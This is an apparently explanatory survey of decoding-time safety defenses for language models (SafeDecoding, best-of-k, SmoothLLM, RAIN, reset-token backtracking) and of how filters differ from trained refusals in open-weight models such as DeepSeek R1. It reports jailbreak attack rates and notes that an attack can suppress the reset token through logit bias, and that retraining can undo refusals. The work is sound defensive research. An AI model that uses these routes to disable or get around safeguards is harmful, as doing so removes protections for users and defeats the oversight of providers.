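Each family of defense has a fairly clear example. *SafeDecoding* (2024) shifts the next-token probabilities toward refusals. ShieldHead, described in *TrajGuard*'s (2026) survey of decoding-time defenses, scores candidate tokens for safety and removes risky ones. Best-of-k generates up to $k$ answers and keeps a safe one. SmoothLLM (2023) takes a vote over the answers to altered prompts, and RAIN (2023) rewinds bad passages. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) trained models to discard an unsafe start, while *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) trained them to delete only the unsafe passage.

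| Defense | Access needed | Must it see a complete answer? | On a live stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing probabilities (SafeDecoding) | Full logits, plus weights to train a second model | No | Streams normally |
| Reward-guided decoding (ShieldHead) | Activations and control over each token | No, but it must judge fragments | Streams, perhaps more slowly |
| Choosing among answers (best-of-k) | Text only | Yes | The user waits for a whole answer |
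| Voting over altered prompts (SmoothLLM) | Text only | Yes, as designed | The user waits for all the copies |
| Rewinding (RAIN) | Control of the generation loop | No | Needs a buffer, because text may still change |
| Discarding an unsafe start (Zhang and colleagues) | Weights, for training | No | Needs a buffer or becomes retraction |
| Deleting the last $x$ tokens (Sel and colleagues) | Weights, for training | No | Needs a buffer or becomes retraction |

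Best-of-k and voting are the two methods that need only text, and neither can stream. A business that rents a closed model can therefore use them for an email drafted in the background, but for live chat it has to rely on the defenses the provider has built in.

#### Changing the next token

SafeDecoding runs the chatbot next to an "expert", a copy that has had extra training in refusing harmful requests. For each candidate token $i$ it computes

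$$p'_i = p_i + \alpha \, (p^{\text{expert}}_i - p_i)$$

If the chatbot would open with "Sure" with probability 0.6 and "Sorry" with 0.3, and the expert's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, then setting $\alpha = 3$ lowers "Sure" to 0.3 and raises "Sorry" to 0.6. A small difference between the models can therefore reverse which word is more likely. The method adjusts only the first few tokens. The chatbot then continues alone, so the answer streams at nearly its usual speed.

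Four types of jailbreak succeeded against the chatbot Vicuna in 88% to 100% of attempts without SafeDecoding and 0% to 4% with it. Llama 2 was harder to attack even without the defense, and SafeDecoding lowered the rates from 2–32% to 0–4%. Both models date from 2023, so the figures are mostly of historical interest. The method also can't stop an answer that opens harmlessly and turns harmful on the second page, because the expert can no longer intervene by then.

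Reward-guided decoding applies throughout the answer. A reward model rates each possible continuation, and the system adds that rating to the logit. After "Her brother, whom everyone believed drowned," the tokens "wrote" and "taught" might have logits of 4 and 3.5. If the reward model gives "wrote" a penalty of 2, the score for "wrote" drops to 2, and "taught", which leads to the harmless story about mending clocks, becomes more likely.

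This works only if the reward model can judge an unfinished sentence, as a streaming classifier must. It can also be slow, since rating 20 candidates for each token at 50 tokens a second takes 1,000 ratings a second for one user. ShieldHead reduces the work by attaching a small safety head to the chatbot's own output layer. TrajGuard tracks how the chatbot's activations change during the answer, without an extra trained model.

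#### Several answers and altered prompts

The version of best-of-k that uses the least compute checks the first answer and generates another only if the first one fails. With this version, most users wait as long as they would for any check that needs the whole answer.

A second try reduces unsafe answers less than it would if the tries were independent. Zhang and colleagues measured a Llama model that gave unsafe answers to 14.4% of harmful prompts when sampling at random. Two independent tries would both be unsafe for only $0.144^2 \approx 2.1\%$ of prompts, but the actual rate was above 2.8% because some prompts tend to draw an unsafe answer every time. An attacker can also try repeatedly. With ten tries per prompt, the same model gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of the prompts.

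SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each and goes with the majority of the responses. It targets attacks that add gibberish to a request, which often stop working when a few characters change. If an attack still works on 30% of the copies and the copies behave independently, at least three of five responses will comply about 16% of the time. A jailbreak in plain English may survive spelling errors much better, and the errors also worsen answers to harmless questions.

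The vote might not need complete answers, because the opening words often show whether a model is refusing. A system could generate 30 tokens from each copy, vote and then stream a winner. At 50 tokens a second, the wait would be about 0.6 seconds. But if an attack asks for a disclaimer first, the answer could win the vote and turn harmful afterwards.

### Rewinding and backtracking

RAIN has the model evaluate its own partial answer and, if the evaluation is bad, goes back to an earlier token and tries another branch. RAIN needs no extra training, but a single answer may require many evaluations, and no sentence is safe to send until the search settles on a branch. An outside developer would need prefilling to imitate it.

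Zhang and colleagues, at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, trained the model to make this decision itself, once, by producing a special reset token. The server then discards everything before the token and keeps what follows. In one example, a user asks for a manifesto urging violence against a company. The model writes "Sure," then the reset token, and then asks what the user wants to achieve without violence.

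#### How the model learns to reset

The training data contain a safe answer $y^+$ and an unsafe answer $y^-$ to the same prompt $x$. The team cut the unsafe answer off at random points until the guard model Llama Guard 2 judged the fragment unsafe. In the first stage, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{reset}, y^+ \mid x, \text{start of } y^-) - \log p(y^+ \mid x)$$

averaged over the examples. The first term teaches the model to reset after an unsafe start and then write the safe answer. The unsafe start appears only as a condition, so the model doesn't learn to write it. The second term is ordinary training on safe answers.

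After this stage alone, the trained Llama model reset in only 0.2% of the safety tests. In a second stage, the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. In some pairs, the better answer starts unsafely and then resets. In others, the better answer is safe and doesn't reset, while the worse one starts safely but switches to an unsafe answer. After the second stage, Llama reset in 49.9% of the tests and the smaller model, Gemma, in 60.6%.

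The table gives the percentage of unsafe results for each model without and with backtracking.

| Test | Gemma | Gemma, backtracking | Llama | Llama, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, likeliest token each time | 10.8 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| The same, random sampling | 25.2 | 7.6 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| At least one unsafe answer in ten | over 80 | 39 | 66 | 16 |
| Attacker writes the opening | 50.4 | 11.6 | 85.0 | 2.6 |
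| AutoDAN | 82.0 | 60.0 | 84.0 | 37.0 |
| GCG | 77.0 | 32.0 | 62.5 | 16.5 |
| Attack designed against backtracking | 82.0 | 27.5 | 73.0 | 21.0 |

GCG searches for a string that makes a harmful answer more likely, and AutoDAN refines handwritten jailbreaks. The last attack also searches for strings that suppress the reset token, using up to an hour of computing per prompt. The improvement is substantial because the training included none of these attacks, although AutoDAN still succeeded more than a third of the time. On a general helpfulness test, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

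One weakness is that Llama Guard 2 both filtered the training data and judged the answers to harmful prompts, so the models may partly have learned what this particular guard accepts.

The provider must also prevent customers from setting the reset token's logit bias to a large negative number, which would switch the defense off. Zhang and colleagues assume that customers can't do this. The provider can use the same setting to adjust the defense. A bias of −5 recovered most of the lost speed at a similar level of safety, while −20 doubled the rate of unsafe answers.

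#### What the user sees

All these results count only the text after the reset. In the GCG test, Llama reset 69% of its answers, and a user watching an unbuffered stream would have seen the text before each reset. The app would then have to clear that text from the screen, which has the same problems as any other retraction.

Zhang and colleagues report that, on the safety tests, backtracking made users wait an average of one extra second for the first token they could keep and lowered the output of useful text by 12%. About half the answers were reset, so each reset added roughly two seconds. But this delay can only be measured afterward. While an answer is running, the server can't know whether its first word will survive, so it has to either show the word or hold it.

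At 50 tokens a second, a fixed buffer of 100 tokens delays every answer by two seconds. The buffer hides a reset at token 80, but after a reset at token 240 the app has to remove 140 tokens the user has already received. The models almost never reset on harmless tasks, so nearly all ordinary users would wait without benefit. A provider could reduce these delays by using the buffer only when a check on the prompt finds something suspicious.

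#### Deleting only the bad passage

A reset near the end of a long answer discards a lot of good text. In a newer method by Sel and colleagues, the model writes one token that identifies the type of violation and another that means "backtrack by $x$ tokens". A program between the model and the user deletes those $x$ tokens and joins the text before them to the text that follows.

In the book club, the model could delete the sentence about Marta's brother and finish with a harmless one. If the buffer still held the whole sentence, the member would notice nothing. Sel and colleagues say that a "small buffer" makes almost real-time correction possible, but they don't measure how large it must be. It has to hold at least $x$ tokens, because the command comes after the violation. A harmful passage of 200 tokens needs four seconds of buffer at 50 tokens a second.

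Training began with safe answers into which the team had inserted harmful passages. A second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a critic model rated the results:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Deleted a real violation and continued safely and usefully | +1 |
| Deleted a real violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted harmless text | −0.5 |
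| Left a violation in the answer | −1 |

The first two rewards are a problem for streamed answers because they score a model that writes harmful text and then deletes it as highly as one that never writes it. Training therefore does little to discourage harmful text that a user might see before the model deletes it. A provider that streams could add a small penalty for every deleted token.

On harmful questions from a collection of real chats, the method cut attack success from 24–28% to 1–2%. When the attack placed harmful text partway through an answer, success fell from 68–81% to 3–7%. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. With a much weaker critic, attack success on the harmful questions was only 2–4%.

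Blocking all backtracking in the finished model raised attack success from 1% to 18%, and blocking it only in the middle of answers raised attack success to 7%. A provider that buffers only the opening of an answer and allows no later deletions would therefore lose some of the protection from backtracking.

The deletion also has to happen where software can still edit the stream, and a gateway may not allow that. The LiteLLM gateway, for instance, lets a check block a streamed answer but not rewrite it.

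### Batching and drafting ahead

Best-of-4 takes four places in the serving engine's batch when all the answers run at once, so a chip with room for 64 answers serves 16 users instead of 64. Rewinding is awkward because the engine stores calculations for every earlier token and has to return each rewound answer to its own earlier point while the others move on.

The two backtracking methods avoid this. The model keeps writing with the discarded text still in its context, and other software removes that text from the output. This uses some extra memory, but the engine can treat the request like any other. Zhang and colleagues think the discarded text may even help the model write a safer replacement.

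Many engines also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Google's use of it in search summaries. If the large model accepts each draft token with probability $a$ and the small model drafts $k$ at a time, one pass yields on average

$$\frac{1 - a^{k+1}}{1 - a}$$

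tokens. With four draft tokens and $a = 0.8$, that is about 3.4. A defense that changes the large model's probabilities also makes it disagree with the drafts more often. If $a$ falls to 0.5, each pass yields only 1.9 tokens. SafeDecoding pays this price for a few tokens, but reward-guided decoding pays it throughout the answer.

A streaming check also has to wait until the large model accepts the drafted text. The small model might draft "wrote" after "believed drowned," and the large model might replace it with "taught". A check that scored the draft would halt a harmless answer because of a word that would never appear in it.

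Drafting can also weaken a model's refusals. The standard acceptance rule keeps the large model's probabilities unchanged, so the danger presumably comes from looser rules that accept more drafts to gain speed. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* warns that early deviations can turn a refusal into compliance without affecting scores on ordinary quality tests. Its remedy, which treats draft tokens differently by position, cut the success of jailbreaks and hidden instructions by up to 92.4% and kept 99.8% of the speed gain. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) points out that the literature on serving systems doesn't treat drafting as a safety matter.

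Some newer defenses use the drafts themselves. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) have a small safety-trained model draft for a larger one. The system uses how often the drafts match the larger model's choices to estimate the risk of a jailbreak, and switches between a helpful and a cautious way of choosing tokens accordingly. The method serves a similar purpose to SafeDecoding but makes the chatbot faster.

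*SafeSpec* (2026) builds safety checks into the drafting process and switches to a slower recovery mode when they find a problem. With a large Qwen model, it answered harmless prompts 2.06 times as fast as an unprotected model without drafting, and entered recovery mode an average of 0.04 times per prompt. It answered jailbreak prompts at 0.87 times the unprotected model's speed, and entered recovery mode an average of 3.81 times per prompt. If 1% of prompts were attacks and all answers were equally long, it would still be about 2.03 times as fast overall.

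Halting a response stops an attack and frees the chip for other users. *SafeSpec* overlooks this option when it argues that the slowdown under attack proves the defense is working, since a defense that kept its full speed must be missing attacks or skipping recovery. Recovery is worth the extra computation mainly when the flagged request may be legitimate and the user should still get an answer.

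## What changes when the weights are public

A business that rents a closed chatbot usually can't read the model's activations or change its logits. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can do both, but the developer no longer controls which checks run alongside the model.

A downloaded model contains whatever the developer trained into its parameters, such as a tendency to answer a request for a bomb recipe with "I can't help with that." Filters, buffers, the code that halts an answer and the app that retracts one are separate software, and they stay with the developer's service. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes enforcement in the serving software, which applies only to the provider's own service, from restrictions in the weights, which go with every copy.

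Backtracking depends partly on the model's weights and partly on the software that runs with them. A model trained to write a reset token will still write it on someone else's computer, but the user will see the discarded text unless the new operator also installs the program that removes it.

### One model in three places

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, so the same model can run in very different surroundings.

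| Where R1 runs | Filters around it | Who can enforce a check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app or API | DeepSeek's | DeepSeek |
| A third-party host | Only those the host adds | The host, and any business that builds an app on its service |
| A private computer | None, unless the owner installs them | The owner |

In its own app, DeepSeek can withdraw an answer that is already on the screen, like the "Tank Man" answer Tangermann described. It can also change its rules for every user at once. When another company hosts R1, that company has this control instead. When R1 runs on a private computer, the owner decides what to check and is often the only user.

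DeepSeek's tests of R1 with and without its risk control system give the best estimate of how much safety the model loses outside the service. The difference was largest under jailbreaks, where 85.9% of the answers were unsafe without the system. Under milder conditions, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that removing the system lowered R1's average safety score on six public benchmarks from 95.0 to 85.9, and its score on questions in 50 languages from 85.9% to 74.2%, about level with GPT-4o's 75.2%. Most of the drop in the average came from one benchmark, HarmBench, where R1 scored 89.3 with the system and 35.0 without it. DeepSeek attributes R1's weak HarmBench result to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

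A downloaded R1 is therefore moderately safe with ordinary users but nearly defenseless against jailbreaks. How much safety is lost without the system depends on the model. Without it, DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the jailbreaks, less than half of R1's rate.

### Telling a filter from a trained refusal

For a closed model, outsiders can rarely tell whether a refusal comes from the weights or from a filter. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that open weights make this easier, because researchers can run the model without the company's filters. The cleanest test would compare answers to the same questions from DeepSeek's app and from the same weights run elsewhere. The comparisons below all differ from this test in some way.

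Fortune compared the online R1 with a version running on a MacBook Pro. The laptop version answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, the suppression of the Uyghurs and President Xi Jinping, but it refused to answer whether Xi had done anything bad. It answered the same question about Donald Trump. The missing filter can't explain all of the difference between the online and laptop versions, because they were different models. The full R1 is too large for a consumer laptop, so Fortune used a distilled version, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers.

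ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* used a design closer to the ideal. It put questions to both the downloadable versions of early Chinese models and the same companies' government-approved services. But the two versions may have differed in their training as well as their filters.

#### What is in the weights

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the restrictions that remain in R1 when people run it themselves. They drew 96 topics from an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and asked R1 30 questions on each. R1 avoided every question on 66 of the topics. The lowest avoidance rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward.

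The team also collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 avoided answering but that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 gave a stock statement favourable to China in response to 97.3% of them and openly refused the other 2.7%, skipping its usual reasoning in both cases. A third-party host that adds no filter will still deliver these statements, which stream like any other answer.

DeepSeek's other models avoided far fewer of the same prompts. DeepSeek-V3, which the team ran through Microsoft's Azure, produced stock statements for 12.92% of them and refusals for 0.48%. Six distilled versions of R1 avoided between 0.15% and 0.30%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the team chose prompts that R1 had failed to answer. Still, a gap this large means that most of R1's political training did not carry over to the distilled models.

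The restriction could easily have carried over to distilled models. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary distillation examples plus 30 in which R1 had avoided a question about Taiwan. The new model then avoided 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, and its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. A distilled model seems to inherit a restriction if its training data contain examples of it. Refusals about weapons might likewise be lost if the training data lack examples of them, but this study tested only politics.

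Other developers can also change the behaviour DeepSeek trained into R1, which otherwise stays in the weights they download. *Six misconceptions about large language models* notes that independent groups have retrained R1 to give factual answers on the suppressed topics while keeping its reasoning ability.

#### What is in the service

Ablove and colleagues tested the filters in DeepSeek's web service, which was running DeepSeek-V3 at the time. The service blocked 88 of their 240 questions at least once.

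The researchers also found 36 replies in which the model itself refused and the filters let the refusal through. All 36 began, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." Naseh and colleagues give the same sentence as an example of a refusal by R1, so it very probably comes from DeepSeek's training, whereas "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope" comes from the service. In this test, V3 openly refused far fewer questions than the filters blocked, although the 36 don't include stock statements that were counted as answers.

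Filters can also affect people who use a model only through its API. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, tested twenty models on questions about company reports. Through DeepSeek's own API, R1 and two versions of V3 all failed on the same five revenue questions about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. The API returned the error "Content Exists Risk". The cause was almost certainly a filter that checks the prompt, because three models were unlikely to refuse exactly the same questions on their own.

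Another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, provided a more direct test. The API of its developer, Moonshot, rejected 20 of the questions as "high risk". Spörer sent the same requests through NanoGPT, a third-party service that forwarded them to Moonshot's servers, and got answers to all 20. Six of the rejected questions concerned Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. Such refusals were rare across the benchmark, with 18 in 23,736 attempts after the Kimi answers were included. But anyone who tests a model through a single route may mistake a filter's rejection for the model's own refusal, or miss a filter that other customers will encounter.

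Liu and colleagues gave ten models the same political requests, changing only the country. Chinese-developed models refused requests about China more often than requests about foreign or fictional places. The gap also appeared among open-weight models, which suggests that part of it comes from the weights, but the experiment couldn't separate the effects of training from those of filters.

### What a host can add

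A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has every level of access described earlier. It can hold text in a buffer, read activations with a probe, change probabilities as SafeDecoding does, or train the model to backtrack. The book club could use its own examples to train a probe that detects spoilers, a check no large provider is likely to offer. A business that rents the same model from a third-party host gains less, because the host decides whether to pass on anything besides text.

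A company that runs its own copy of the model also controls when the model changes. An update can push a probe's false alarm rate far from its target, so the company can keep the old model until it has reset the probe's threshold for the new one. A customer of a closed service may learn of an update only after it has happened.

A host that uses a published guard can skip much of the training. *PGuard*, Alibaba's probe, comes in versions for the company's open Qwen3.5 models and can be installed without changing the serving engine's code. The host can set a separate threshold for each category of risk and choose whether to only report an alarm, stop the answer or steer it elsewhere.

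A company that hosts DeepSeek's models can't use PGuard as is, because the probe works only with the model it was trained on. It could use a separate guard that reads text, such as Qwen3Guard-Stream, but that takes more computing. Fine-tuning can also make a probe less reliable, so a company that adapts Qwen3.5 to its own business should retest PGuard before relying on it.

### What developers recommend

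DeepSeek advises anyone who offers R1 as a service to build a risk control system like its own. It has published the full instructions for the model that reviews conversations, DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are also open. DeepSeek describes the keyword list that selects conversations for review only in general terms, so a host would have to write one. The host could also improve on DeepSeek's system by holding each answer until the review is finished, and could replace the rule about "local policies" with the laws of its own country.

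OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) similarly warns that some developers will need extra safeguards to match the protections OpenAI builds into its own services.

Many hosts get less guidance than this. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in January 2026. Almost all had a model card (a page describing the model), and 75.2% of the 500 had a section on safety, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy. Alibaba has such a policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but their cards don't mention it. The survey didn't count how many developers recommend a guard model, which would be the most useful figure here.

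### Nobody can make a private operator use them

All of these tools depend on an operator who wants to use them. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor and limit use, cut off abusers and update the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all of these powers over any copy that someone has downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts the lack of central monitoring among the main risks of open weights.

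Even operators who are willing to run safety checks may use outdated ones. When Anthropic found that its system was halting answers too late, it had only one service to fix. The developer of an open model can publish a fix but can't recall the copies already in circulation or guarantee that users will adopt the fix, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

A licence requiring every operator to run a guard would be hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for military purposes although the licence prohibited it. Chae and colleagues add that 61.4% of the models in their sample have permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which leave little legal room to limit use. Developers also rarely have a practical way to find out what others do with their models.

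The objection is weaker for companies than for individuals. A company that offers a chatbot to the public has customers and an address, so a government can require it to filter answers, whoever trained the model. China already requires this of its own providers. A person who runs a model alone at home is much harder to regulate. Buffers and retraction also make little sense in that case, because the user they are meant to keep text from can switch them off. They may still help if the owner sets up the model for someone else, such as a child.

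The remaining safeguard against a determined private user is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, which OpenAI acknowledges attackers could undo by further training. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the company therefore trained a copy to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to this copy without that training, so OpenAI concluded that the release would not add much to the danger.

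That argument works only while the new model is no more dangerous than those already public. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recommends withholding the weights of the most capable models and keeping weaker models open for private use, research and independent audits. As a compromise, *Beyond the Binary* proposes letting only verified researchers download models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value.
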